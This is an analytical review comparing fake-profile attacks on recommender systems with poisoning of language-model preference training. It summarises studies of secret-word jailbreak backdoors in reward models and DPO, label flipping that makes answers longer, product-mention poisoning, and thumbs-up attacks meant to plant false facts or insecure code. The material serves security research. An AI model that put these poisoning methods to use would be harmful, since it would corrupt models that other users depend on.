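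The Amazon experiment is weaker evidence about recommenders than it appears. Wu and colleagues turned star ratings for home and kitchen products into comparisons between review texts, then trained a model to score the text. The model had no separate vectors for users or items, so the result shows that a reward model trained on shopping data is vulnerable, but not that collaborative filtering is.

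Four existing defences that Wu and colleagues tested gave little protection. Two of them, spectral outlier detection and Meta-Sift, try to remove poisoned examples before training. The third trains a model, discards the comparisons that fit it worst, and trains again. The fourth, ALIBI, adds random noise to the labels and then corrects for it statistically, which limits the influence of any single label. On the language-model data, Meta-Sift was impractical to run at that scale, and the other three had no significant effect. ALIBI did best on the Amazon data, where it cut the success rate of an attack on 10% of labels from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion. The test unrealistically favoured the defence that discards badly fitting comparisons, because it was set to remove one and a half times as many comparisons as the attacker had flipped, and a real provider would not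 know that number.

An attacker with fake accounts is weaker than one who can flip labels. In the kettle example, someone who can reverse existing votes needs to reverse only 11, because each reversal takes a vote from A and gives it to B. An attacker with fake accounts can't change anyone else's votes, so they need 21 new ones. They also can't search the provider's data for the most useful votes to reverse. When Wu and colleagues let the attacker see only part of the data in the robot and game experiments, success declined fairly slowly, but the attacker could still choose which labels to flip in that part.

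Dishonest annotators are a closer match. The safety dataset comes from a collection of about 330,000 pairs labelled by 70 people, so four of them could poison nearly 6% of it. Wu and colleagues recommend recruiting many annotators, giving each a small fraction of the work, and taking a majority vote on each comparison. A popular assistant already has many raters, but its developer usually can't take a majority vote because each answer appears in only one person's chat.

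Later papers address some of the remaining gaps. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the minimum cost of flipping enough labels to steer a reward model towards a chosen target. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) gives a theory of attackers who generate new preference data, which is closer to what fake accounts do. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) studied attacks on DPO, which has no reward model to poison. They found that in a simplified version of DPO, flipping one label shifts the training signal by an amount that doesn't depend on the model's current parameters. An attacker can therefore calculate each label's shift in advance and look for a small set of flips that adds up to the desired change. The same mathematics can sometimes prove that no set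 of a given size would produce that change.

### Where the analogy could break

A recommender's catalogue exists before anyone rates it, and honest and false ratings of a popular film accumulate on the same entry. An assistant writes each answer in response to a prompt, so an attacker can ask about a subject that almost nobody else raises, where there are few honest ratings to outweigh the false ones. This advantage is limited because the model, not the attacker, writes the answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed around that limit. The attacker chose only the prompt and the rating, and worded the prompt so that the model would produce the desired text some of the time. The prompt also had to resemble the questions that other people would later ask, or the effect might not carry over to them.

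Each item in a matrix-factorization recommender has its own vector, so a false rating mostly affects the item it concerns. A language model uses the same weights for every question, so false ratings can spread from an artificial prompt to ordinary questions, as they did in Hillel and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. But the attacker has less control over where they spread, and earlier training also shapes those weights. In most of the open-ended tests, the model's answers reverted to what it had learned earlier. Insecure code was the main exception, and Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a model's existing habit than to teach it a new fact. Shared weights thus help the provider resist invented facts, but they help the attacker when the model already tends towards the desired behaviour.

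A fake profile in a recommender needs a history like that of the audience it is meant to influence. Ordinary preference tuning can count a false vote without any such history, and Anthropic states that it does not combine a user's feedback with that person's other conversations. The lack of a history requirement helps the attacker during training, whatever checks the provider makes on accounts beforehand.

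Language models are updated more slowly than recommenders, which mostly favours the provider. Someone attacking a recommender can often add a few fake profiles, see whether the target rises, and adjust. Jackson and colleagues write that most providers of language models release a new one only every few months. By then the provider may have closed the attacker's accounts. The attacker also can't easily tell what caused a change in ChatGPT, because OpenAI combines many small adjustments in each update. But if an attack succeeds, the poisoned behaviour may last until the next release, unless the provider notices it and goes back to an older version.

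Cursor updates its model every few hours, which is much closer to a recommender's pace, and its users typically react to an edit within an hour. Even so, Jackson and colleagues describe the training signal as noisy and say that training needs large batches to show progress. Each cycle draws on billions of tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), which would dilute a small group's ratings. Jackson and colleagues also watch for odd trends. When Composer began asking questions to avoid making risky edits, they noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. They expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as coding assistants take on longer tasks. Each false rating might then have more influence.

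The last difference is that providers mix users' ratings with other training signals. Suppose an automatic check of correctness scores answer A 0.5 points above B and makes up 80% of the total score, while the reward model trained on votes makes up the other 20%. The check puts A ahead by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points, so B needs a lead of more than 2 points in the reward model to overtake it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that takes 444 votes for B against A's 60, so the attacker needs 404 false votes instead of 21. These weights are invented, but the attacker needs more false votes whenever another signal correctly scores B below A.

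If the check finds both answers equally correct, it adds nothing to either side, and 21 false votes are enough again. An assistant's choice between two similar products, or its tone on a disputed subject, may be just as exposed. A provider can also weaken the check's protection by accident, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. OpenAI has since said it may let volunteers test some models and give direct feedback before release. That could expose problems like flattery earlier, but it would also give an attacker another way to submit false feedback.

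## How fake profiles change a recommender

Since the early 2000s, researchers have tested whether a small minority of false ratings changes what a recommender shows other users. In most of this work, the attacker can open accounts and rate items but can't alter anyone else's ratings, so the attack's success depends on what each fake account rates.

### The contents of a fake profile

A fake profile normally contains a rating of the target item, usually the highest or lowest on the scale. In a recommender that compares users, this rating has no effect by itself, because an account with no other history doesn't resemble any other user. The attacker therefore adds filler ratings of other items to make the account look like a real user with ordinary tastes.

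The filler often includes popular items, because a fake account that rates the best-known films has something in common with much of the audience. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard design, the bandwagon attack, which takes 10% of the filler from the most popular tenth of the catalogue and the rest from other items. To reach a narrower audience, an attacker can choose filler that this audience likes, such as horror films for horror fans.

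*Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) calls promoting an item a "push" and demoting it a "nuke". The obvious way to demote an item is to give it the lowest rating, but an attacker can also promote its rivals so that they take its place on a list of, say, ten suggestions. If a service records only clicks or purchases, an attacker can't give low ratings and would have to promote rivals instead. Demotion can usually achieve less than promotion, because the typical item already appears on few people's lists.

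### Displacing neighbours and moving vectors

Suppose a recommender predicts Ana's rating of a film by averaging the ratings of the two most similar users who have rated it. They gave it 2 and 3 stars, so the prediction is 2.5. An attacker adds two fake profiles that resemble Ana more closely than these two users do, and both rate the film 5 stars. The fake profiles become Ana's two nearest neighbours, and the prediction rises to 5. The honest ratings are still in the data, but they no longer count towards Ana's prediction. If the fake profiles had resembled Ana slightly less than either real user did, the prediction would have stayed at 2.5.

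Real systems use more neighbours. If twenty neighbours rate the film 2.5 on average and two fake accounts displace two typical ones, the prediction rises only to 2.75. The attacker needs twenty fake neighbours to reach 5. Lam and Riedl's recommender used twenty and also corrected for how generous each person is:

prediction = Ana's average rating + weighted average of (neighbour's rating of the film − neighbour's average rating)

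A fake account that averages 3.6 stars and gives the target 5 therefore counts as 1.4 stars above average. If all of Ana's neighbours are such accounts and her own average is 3.2, the recommender predicts that she will give the target 4.6. The recommender also reduced the similarity between two users who had rated fewer than 50 of the same films. With five films in common, the similarity fell to a tenth of its original value, so a fake profile with little filler had almost no influence.

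In matrix factorization, which doesn't use neighbours, a false rating changes the item's vector. Suppose each film's vector is a single number, every user's is 1, and there is no penalty for large values. The best-fitting number for a film is then its average rating. If ten people rate a film 3 on average, two false fives raise the prediction to 3.33 for everybody. If a thousand people have rated it, the same two raise it to only 3.004. With longer vectors, the prediction rises most for users whose vectors resemble those of the fake accounts, which depend largely on the filler ratings.

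### Random and average profiles

Lam and Riedl ran their experiments on about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, their research group's film site. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake accounts, equal to 0.3% to 1.3% of the real users, and attacked 22 films that ranged from unreleased titles to long-standing favourites. In a random profile, the filler ratings varied around 3.6 stars, the average for the whole site. In an average profile, each filler rating varied around that film's own average, which MovieLens showed to its users, so the attacker needed no access to individual ratings.

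Half of the searches for recommendations on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films, so Lam and Riedl counted how many target films appeared in each user's top 40. Before the attack, the average was 0.57. Adding 100 average profiles raised that number by 1,918%, to about 11.5 of the 22 targets. Even 25 random profiles raised it to about 4.6. Using 100 average profiles to demote the films reduced the number by 75%.

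Films with few ratings were much easier to promote. The number of ratings a film already had accounted for 87% of the variation in how far 100 average profiles pushed it up the lists. Lam and Riedl also tried neighbourhoods of 500 users instead of 20, expecting this to make it harder for fake accounts to crowd out real ones, but the attack worked slightly better. A likely reason is that 18 of the 22 films had fewer than 500 ratings, so the larger neighbourhood couldn't add enough honest ratings for them.

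A second recommender, which compared items instead of users, resisted the attacks far better. It predicted Ana's rating of a film from her own ratings of similar films. Fake accounts can change which films count as similar, but not her ratings. The strongest promotion raised the average number of targets in the top 40 from 0.24 to 0.79. Using random profiles to demote films backfired, making the targets appear up to 333% more often, and Lam and Riedl were unsure why.

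These attacks took more effort than the small number of accounts suggests, because each fake account rated every film in the catalogue. With 100 accounts, that came to about 340,000 false ratings. Those accounts made up 1.3% of users but supplied a quarter of all the ratings. Lam and Riedl had not tried to reduce the effort or hide the attack, and they acknowledge that an operator could easily find the fake accounts by looking for users with unreasonably many ratings.

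### Profiles designed by optimization

Later researchers calculated the fake ratings instead of following fixed recipes. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to design fake profiles against recommenders that use matrix factorization. The method starts with random fake ratings and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that helps the attacker, using the same kind of calculation as Wu and colleagues' gradient-based attack. The attacker may want to raise one film's predicted rating, make all predictions worse, or promote a film while disturbing the other predictions as little as possible.

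Li and colleagues tested the method on a MovieLens collection of 20 million ratings by 138,000 users. They assumed the attacker knew every rating, the algorithm and its settings. The optimized profiles changed the target's predicted rating more than random ones did. However, the basic method rated randomly chosen films, and a statistical test could distinguish its profiles from real ones. A second method started with ratings typical of real users and gave up some of the effect to make the profiles look more real. The same test could not distinguish these profiles from real ones.

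Li and colleagues measured predicted ratings, not how often the recommender suggested the target, and an attack can affect the two very differently. In Lam and Riedl's item-based recommender, 100 average profiles raised the targets' predicted ratings by 0.47 stars and their presence in the top 40 by 117%. A hundred random profiles raised predicted ratings by only 0.07 stars but presence in the top 40 by 229%. A small increase is enough to move a film into the list if it was just below the cutoff, but a film ranked far lower can gain half a star and still not appear.

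*Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020), by Tang, Wen and Wang, finds that earlier optimized attacks were weaker than they could have been because they took shortcuts in calculating how fake ratings would affect the target recommender after retraining. Most also assumed that the attacker knew the recommender perfectly, which made the attacks look easier than they would be in practice. Tang and colleagues instead designed fake profiles using the attacker's own model and studied whether they also worked on a different one.

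Huang and colleagues attacked a neural recommender that combines matrix factorization with a network that can learn more complicated patterns. They trained a copy of the recommender to favour the target item, used it to predict what each fake user would like, and chose 30 filler items per account from the highest predictions. They also reduced the chance that the same filler items would appear in every profile. They used two MovieLens collections and a set of listening data from the music site Last.fm with 701 users and 1,594 artists.

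The table gives the percentage of real users who found a randomly chosen target among their ten recommendations, with fake accounts equal to 5% of real users:

| Attack | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.17% | 0.24% |
| Random filler | 0.78% | 0.69% | 2.16% |
| Bandwagon | 0.81% | 0.80% | 1.76% |
| Li and colleagues' optimized profiles | 0.90% | 0.60% | 2.10% |
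| Huang and colleagues' profiles | 1.51% | 0.99% | 2.43% |

Optimizing the fake profiles helped less than one might expect. On Last.fm, accounts with random filler achieved most of the effect of the best attack. On the largest dataset, Li and colleagues' profiles did worse than random ones, although they were designed for a different type of recommender. Having each fake account rate the target mattered more. When Huang and colleagues dropped this requirement, the three older attacks had virtually no effect on MovieLens-100K, and their own attack reached 0.64% of users instead of 1.51%.

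A large relative increase can still be a small absolute one. On Last.fm, the best attack raised the share of users who were recommended unpopular target artists more than 50-fold, but only from 0.03% to 1.61%. The absolute numbers are also small for randomly chosen targets. On MovieLens-1M, which has about 6,000 users, the attacker used about 300 fake accounts to reach about 50 additional people. On Last.fm, 35 fake accounts reached about 15 more. When fake accounts equaled 0.5% of users, the best attack on MovieLens-100K raised the share of users who were recommended the target from 0.25% to 0.34%.

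### Results in 2025

*IndirectAD* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) responds to the criticism that attacks are unrealistic if they need 1% or more of a platform's users to be fake. Its attack promotes a target item through a second item, the trigger, which the audience would like more readily. In the paper's example, the target is a political hat and the trigger is a headband. Every fake account interacts with both, so the recommender learns that the two go together. The headband is easier to promote than the hat, and the recommender begins to suggest the hat to people who like headbands. To choose the trigger, the attacker estimates how much a first round of optimization would help promote each candidate.

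Wang and colleagues tested the attack on two sets of Amazon purchases, on games from the Steam store and on MovieLens-1M. The attacker had half of the data and designed the profiles on a matrix-factorization model. The recommenders under attack were a model of the same kind and two neural ones. On the Amazon books data, with fake accounts equal to 0.1% of users and a fairly popular book as the target, the results were as follows:

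- When the audience was a random third of all users, the book went from almost nobody's top 20 to between 0.28% and 0.50% of them, depending on the recommender.
- When the audience was a group with similar tastes, the share rose from zero to between 0.76% and 1.14%.
- Tang and colleagues' attack, which Wang and colleagues used for comparison, achieved nothing in most of these cases and at best reached 0.10%.

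Halving the number of fake accounts sometimes reduced the effect by much more than half. For the random third of users, the share under matrix factorization fell from 0.40% to 0.01%. Books outside the most popular quarter were also harder to promote, with shares of 0.07% to 0.15%. Lam and Riedl found the opposite for neighbour-based recommenders, where obscure items were easier to promote. Fake accounts can dominate the few ratings of an obscure item, but in the newer systems they still have to get it ranked above everything else a user might like.

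Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their hit rates may look modest, but their attack did better per fake account than Huang and colleagues' did. A share of 0.40% in a third of the user base is 0.13% of all users, so each fake account put the book in front of roughly 1.3 people in the audience. Neither experiment came close to reaching a few hundred people per account. The fans in Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's playlist experiment did much better than either.

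### False clicks in real people's histories

Two groups tested related attacks on live services. In *Take This Personally* (2013), Xing, Meng and colleagues changed what YouTube, Amazon and Google showed to particular people, without using fake accounts. When someone visited a web page the attacker controlled, the page made that person's browser send hidden requests, which the service recorded as the person's own views or searches. The service then personalized its suggestions using a partly false history.

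On YouTube, Xing and colleagues promoted videos from 100 popular channels to newly created accounts. They succeeded every time, and the promoted videos took both places YouTube reserved for personal suggestions beside a video. They also promoted one moderately popular channel to 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, and 14 saw its videos in their suggestions. Accounts with longer histories were generally harder to influence, though the promoted videos appeared nearly 80% of the time for one account with almost 3,500 previous views.

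An attack on Amazon targeted the 100 best-selling products in each of 32 categories and promoted about 78% of them. It worked less well on products chosen at random, because many had few connections to other products. On Google, an attack using short-term personalization raised 44% of the pages already in the first ten results and brought 28% of the pages from further down into the first ten. That effect lasted at most ten minutes or four searches. A longer-lasting version raised only 17% of the pages already in the first ten.

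All of these changes affected only the recommendations of the person whose history contained the false clicks, so the experiments are better evidence of how strongly a service responds to one person's history than of how false ratings affect other people. The experiments also relied on a weakness that a website can fix by checking that requests come from its own pages.

One part of the YouTube test did change shared data. Xing and colleagues uploaded two new videos and asked volunteers to watch one after the other. After fewer than 70 views of each, YouTube had linked the two. When the researchers added one of them to the histories of new accounts, YouTube suggested the other, placing it first beside 80 of 114 test videos. New accounts without the false history did not see it. A few dozen people could therefore link two obscure videos, but YouTube would suggest one only to people who had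 watched the other.

### False co-visits

Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) directly attacked shared links of this kind in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*. Many sites count co-visits, the times people view two items in the same session, and use the counts to fill the list of related items on each item's page. To correct for popularity, a site can divide the number of co-visits by the product of the two items' total views.

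Suppose page A has 1,000 views. Item B has 200 views and 40 co-visits with A, so its score is 40 / (1,000 × 200) = 0.00020. The target has 50 views and 5 co-visits with A, so its score is 5 / (1,000 × 50) = 0.00010. An attacker then views A and the target together ten times. This raises the target's score to 15 / (1,010 × 60) = 0.00025, while B's stays at about 0.00020. If the site lists only one related item and the target meets its minimum popularity, everyone who opens A now sees the target instead of B. Ten false visits can be enough even on a site with millions of users, because the target only has to outscore the other items competing for a place on that page.

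An attacker has to choose which pages to attack and how many false visits to make to each, and Yang and colleagues solve this by optimization. To demote an item, the attacker strengthens its competitors until they push it off the lists. Yang and colleagues consider three levels of knowledge: an insider who can see all the counts, an outsider on a site such as YouTube that shows how often people have viewed each item, and an outsider on a site such as Amazon or eBay that shows only the lists. An outsider can estimate the missing counts from how the lists change after false visits.

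Yang and colleagues tested the attacks on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn over about 21 days, checking the recommendation lists 48 to 72 hours after each round of fake visits. They reported that the attacks were feasible and effective. The altered recommendations could reach any visitor who opened an attacked page, unlike most of the changes in Xing and colleagues' experiments. Yang and colleagues recommend counting only visits by registered users, which suggests that an attacker might not need accounts.

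### How realistic the experiments are

The stronger objections to offline experiments are that they use small datasets and let every fake account into training. The objection that they give the attacker too much knowledge is weaker. Lam and Riedl's attacker needed only published averages. When Huang and colleagues gave their attacker 30% of the ratings in MovieLens-1M, the share of users reached fell only from 0.99% to 0.92%, and the attack still worked on recommenders whose design the attacker didn't know. Ratings on sites such as Amazon and Yelp are also public, although clicks and viewing times generally aren't.

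Scale is a more serious problem. Five per cent of MovieLens-1M's users is about 300 accounts, but on a service with 100 million users it would be five million. Even the 0.05% in Wang and colleagues' smallest attack would be 50,000 accounts. Larger services also have more items competing for each place in a list, and experiments on a few thousand films can't show how much that matters.

Most of these experiments also trained the recommender on all the fake profiles, whereas a real provider would try to remove them first. Huang and colleagues did add a detector, and it missed enough fake accounts for the attack to keep working. But it examined only patterns in the ratings, while a provider can also see devices, network addresses and payments.

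Offline studies may also underestimate attacks because they stop after one round of training and so miss how users react to the changed recommendations. On a live service, people who see a promoted item may click on it and supply genuine data in its favour. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment in which users shifted their own ratings towards false predictions the recommender showed them. However, honest users who dislike the item could push it back down.

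The live tests resolve part of the objection. Outsiders changed recommendations on some of the world's largest sites without inside knowledge, and whatever filters those sites used did not stop them. A site's size gave little protection because the attackers targeted one person's history or one page's list. But neither test inserted complete fake profiles into a live recommender and measured the effect on users in general, which is what the offline studies simulate. The tests are also nine and thirteen years old, and the large platforms have since rebuilt much of their software. Premise 2 is well supported for lists that depend on a small amount of local data. For a large modern recommender that learns from all its users, the best offline result is a gain of about 1% of a chosen audience.

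## How false ratings change a language model

Someone who attacks a recommender chooses both the item and the rating. An assistant writes its own answers, so an attacker who wants to reward a particular answer first has to get it into the training data. Experiments on language models differ mainly in how much control the attacker has over that data. The most powerful attackers can write or relabel the preference data, as a dishonest annotator might, while the least powerful can only send prompts. An ordinary user falls between the two, because they can send prompts and rate the replies but can't write the replies themselves.

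The early experiments mostly assumed the most powerful attacker. They are partly outdated, because they used small, old models, and later researchers succeeded with fewer false labels or gave the attacker less control. But they show how a false label can change a reward model without changing the assistant.

### Attackers who write or relabel preference data

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a dishonest annotator who wants to disable an assistant's safety training. The annotator writes prompts that ask for something harmful, ends each with a secret word, and votes for the more harmful of the two answers. If the attack works, the trained assistant has a backdoor triggered by the secret word. It obeys any harmful request that contains the word and behaves well otherwise.

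To simulate this, Rando and Tramèr took about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had published, in which people had picked the less harmful of two answers. They added the secret word to a random fraction of the prompts and swapped the winning and losing answers. They trained reward models on the result and used them to tune two versions of Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the smaller reward model gave the harmless answer the higher score, and whether the trigger worked on the tuned assistants:

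| Poison share | Reward model's accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger | Trigger works on the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, more strongly |

Poisoning just 0.5% of the comparisons, about 212, cut the reward model's accuracy to 42.5% when the trigger was present. The assistants changed only when 5% were poisoned, about 2,100. The reward model learns directly from the false labels, but an assistant learns from the scores its own answers receive. If it rarely writes harmful answers, even a badly poisoned reward model has few to reward, which is probably one reason it took more false labels to change the assistants. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that this kind of training tolerates false labels because honest annotators disagree so often.

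A share of 3% was enough when the researchers tuned the assistant for two rounds instead of one, although the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. It was also enough when they poisoned only conversations about murder, but that backdoor had little effect on other topics. They thought 5% was probably impractical for a real attacker. Their experiment also favored the attacker, because nobody checked the labels and the developer reused the annotators' prompts, including the secret word, when tuning the assistant.

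In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) allowed the attacker to reverse labels but not to edit prompts. The attacker aims to make the assistant's answers longer, which costs customers more when a provider charges by the token. Their method, RankPoison, first finds comparisons that the shorter answer won. It discards those whose reversal would most disturb a reward model trained on clean data, then reverses the remaining ones with the largest difference in length.

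In a test of RankPoison, an attack that reverses selected labels to make a model's answers longer, researchers reversed 5% of the labels in a dataset of about 330,000 comparisons and used it to tune LLaMA-7B, an older Meta model. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than an unpoisoned one to 73.10% of prompts, and its answers averaged 86 tokens instead of 63. When the researchers instead reversed randomly chosen comparisons that the shorter answer had won, the poisoned model gave the longer answer to 57.09% of prompts. RankPoison raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%, while random choice raised it to 13.7%, so a safety test would be less likely to reveal RankPoison. However, to choose labels as RankPoison does, an attacker has to see the whole dataset and train a reward model on it.

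In another test, Wang and colleagues reversed comparisons only when the question began with "How". The poisoned model then gave longer answers to 70% of such questions and 54% of others. A trigger like this affects ordinary users, unlike a secret word that they would never type by chance.

The attacker in *Best-of-Venom* wants the assistant to mention a particular name, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, favourably or unfavourably. The attacker adds new comparisons to a public dataset, using another language model to help write the winning answers. The experiment poisoned 1% of the comparisons in one dataset and 4.6% in another. The assistant was FLAN-T5 XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. It wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the assistant trained on the winners. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 combinations of name, tone and dataset met the study's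 test of success: the share of answers mentioning the name in the intended tone had to trend upward and end at 10% or more.

In ten of the twelve favourable attacks, the name appeared in at least 95% of answers, even when it had nothing to do with the question. Users would notice this at once. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they appeared in at most 3% of answers.

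The poisoned answers in *Best-of-Venom* also entered the data for the earlier stage of training, in which the model imitates good answers. The study estimates that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the clean assistant already mentioned the name in more than about 5.3% of its answers. A clean reward model choosing among a poisoned assistant's answers rarely picked the ones with the name unless most of the answers contained it. The study therefore recommends taking the data for the two stages from different sources.

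### Poisoning DPO

DPO trains the assistant on comparisons without a reward model, so false labels affect the assistant directly. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) repeated the secret-word attack on DPO, using the same Anthropic comparisons and three models with about 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma).

When the comparisons were chosen at random, poisoning DPO took 4% to 5% of them, as it had with the method Rando and Tramèr tested. But an attacker who chose the comparisons carefully needed only 0.5%. The attacker first trains a model on the clean data, then finds the comparisons in which that model has learned to favour the winning answer most strongly, and reverses them. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned models' answers from 1 to 5. For Llama 2, after five passes through the data, 0.5% of carefully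 chosen comparisons produced a rating of 3.42, practically the same as the 3.43 produced by 4% chosen at random.

Rando and Tramèr had tried a similar selection when they attacked the reward model. They chose the conversations where the two answers differed most in harmfulness, but this gave them little advantage. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that training in two stages makes reward-model methods more resistant to well-chosen labels.

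An outsider would find this selection hard to copy. The best comparisons depended on the model, and those for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for the other two. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of comparisons, so a public model might sometimes help an attacker choose comparisons for a secret one. The attacker would still have to reverse labels in data that only the provider holds.

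The trigger made a bigger difference than the choice of which labels to reverse. Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to reverse 25% of the labels to make Mistral generally harmful, even when they chose the labels carefully, and 50% when they chose at random. They call this impractical. *Best-of-Venom* needed no trigger and only 1% to 5% false comparisons, probably because few of the honest comparisons trained the model not to mention Coca-Cola. By contrast, most of the comparisons in the safety data still trained Mistral to avoid harm.

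A secret trigger works for an attacker who plans to type the word, but not for one who wants an assistant to recommend a product to strangers, who won't know the word. For the second kind of attack, the low shares of poisoned data in the backdoor experiments are misleading, and *Best-of-Venom* is a better guide to how much data the attacker must poison.

From 2023 to 2024, the smallest share of poisoned data that produced a general backdoor in a finished model fell from about 5% to 0.5%, but only for an attacker with full access to the data. These models are far smaller than today's commercial assistants, but greater size may not offer much protection. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and *PoisonBench* (2024), which tested 21 models, found that larger ones were not inherently safer.

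### Attackers who supply only prompts

A company may use its chatbot users' prompts to tune its next model, with a reward model scoring the new answers. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, tested whether prompts alone can corrupt this process. Their attacker gives no ratings and knows nothing about the company's reward model.

The attack exploits errors in the reward model, which sometimes gives a toxic answer a high score. The attacker looks for prompts that contain a particular word, such as a politician's name, and produce toxic answers that score well. One method selects these prompts from an existing collection by testing them on a small public model. The other modifies prompts so that the model tends to repeat a toxic sentence that scores well. When the company tunes its assistant on these prompts, its own reward model gives the toxic answers high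 scores, so the assistant learns to be toxic whenever the name comes up.

Chen and colleagues poisoned 1% of 4,000 training prompts, or about 40, and used the set to tune the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. With the modified prompts, a toxicity classifier scored the tuned model's answers at 0.254 on average when the name was present and 0.078 when it was not, a difference of 226.9%. With the selected prompts, the difference was 26.5%. Of the shares tested, 1% had the largest effect with one method and the smallest with the other, so toxicity did not rise steadily with the share of poisoned prompts.

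By one estimate, 2 to 10 malicious users could supply 1% of the prompts. This assumes training sets of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts and about 38 prompts per user, the average in the data for InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT. A popular assistant can now draw on far more prompts.

The reward models in the experiment were also much simpler than those a company would use: small classifiers that detected hate speech, toxic comments or positive sentiment. An answer can score well on one of these and still score badly on helpfulness or accuracy, which commercial reward signals also cover. The experiments are too small to support Chen and colleagues' claim that a hidden compromise is "potentially inevitable" wherever companies train on users' prompts, whatever the reward model.

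This attack uses no false ratings, so it isn't strictly feedback poisoning. It is relevant because a thumbs rating on ChatGPT or Claude also submits the conversation, so an attacker who rates answers also chooses training prompts.

### An ordinary user with prompts and ratings

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* is the closest to a fake user of a recommender. The attacker can only type prompts and press thumbs up or thumbs down, so they have to get the model to write the false answer before rewarding it.

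The attacker's prompt must resemble the questions that other people will later ask. It must also make the model give the false answer reasonably often, but not always. A user can't reward an answer that never appears, and rewarding one the model was certain to give achieves little. The best prompt makes the false answer and a harmless alternative about equally likely.

These two conditions follow from the losses that KTO and DPO use. A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible. Both losses measure how far training has changed the probability of an answer:

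r(answer) = log(probability now / probability in the frozen copy)

The frozen copy is the model as it was before this training, so r starts at zero and rises as the answer becomes more likely. KTO needs one rated answer:

loss for a thumbs up = 1 − σ(β(r − z))

loss for a thumbs down = 1 − σ(β(z − r))

DPO needs a preferred answer and a rejected one:

loss = −log σ(β(r(preferred) − r(rejected)))

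The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. In KTO, z measures how far the model has moved from the copy on that prompt overall, and it also starts at zero. The loss falls when an answer with a thumbs up becomes more likely or one with a thumbs down becomes less likely.

Suppose the attacker's prompt leaves the model with only two possible answers. It gives the false one with probability p and the harmless one with probability 1 − p. Inside the model, p depends on a score s, the false answer's lead over the harmless one, through p = σ(s). The attacker wants training to raise s. At the start of training, the slope of the KTO loss gives the size of each push:

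- A thumbs up on the false answer raises s in proportion to 1 − p. The attacker gets to give one in a fraction p of attempts.
- A thumbs down on the harmless answer raises s in proportion to p. The attacker gets to give one in a fraction 1 − p of attempts.

The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

A rating's average effect is largest when p, the probability of the false answer, is 50%. At 10% or 90% it is 36% of the maximum, and at 1% or 99% it is 4%. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts with a prompt that produces the false answer 1% of the time. They can reward that answer about once, and their 99 thumbs-down ratings each have a tiny effect, because the harmless answer is so likely that a small change in s hardly alters its probability. Together, the 100 ratings have about the same effect as four ratings on a prompt where p is 50%.

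DPO leads to the same result in a different way. Once the attacker has one false answer and one harmless answer to compare, the push on s doesn't depend on p. But the model must first produce one of each. If it writes two answers independently, the chance of this is again 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 50% and about 2% when p is 1%.

These figures are only a guide, because real answers contain many tokens and a model chooses each one from far more than two options. They also describe only the model's response to the attacker's own prompt. The ratings affect other people only if the change carries over to ordinary questions, and no formula guarantees that.

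### Results on multiple-choice questions

The main experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* used KTO to tune Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In the first experiment, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers that stood in for feedback from honest users. The attacker wanted the model to treat an invented jungle animal called a wag as real.

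The researchers tested the model on questions with two possible answers, one false and one harmless, and recorded which answer it assigned the higher probability. Before training, it assigned the false answer the higher probability 5% of the time. After training, this rose to 51%, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had included the kind of question used in the test. The attack was stronger, reaching 97%, when the attacker could write the answers directly into the training data.

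The researchers then tested false financial news, including reports of a cancelled iPhone and a sudden 9% fall in the stock market. The model's preference for the false headlines rose from 34% to 80.7%. The researchers attribute the high starting figure to the weakness of such a small model. The attack therefore succeeded partly because the model knew little about the subject.

In the third experiment, the attacker rewarded computer code that contacts a financial website without checking that the site is genuine, a flaw that would let a criminal intercept the connection. When 2,000 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned, the model preferred the insecure code in 53% of multiple-choice tests, compared with at most 3% before. The 2025 version of the paper says that a few hundred ratings are enough to shift a model's behaviour, but this experiment used far more.

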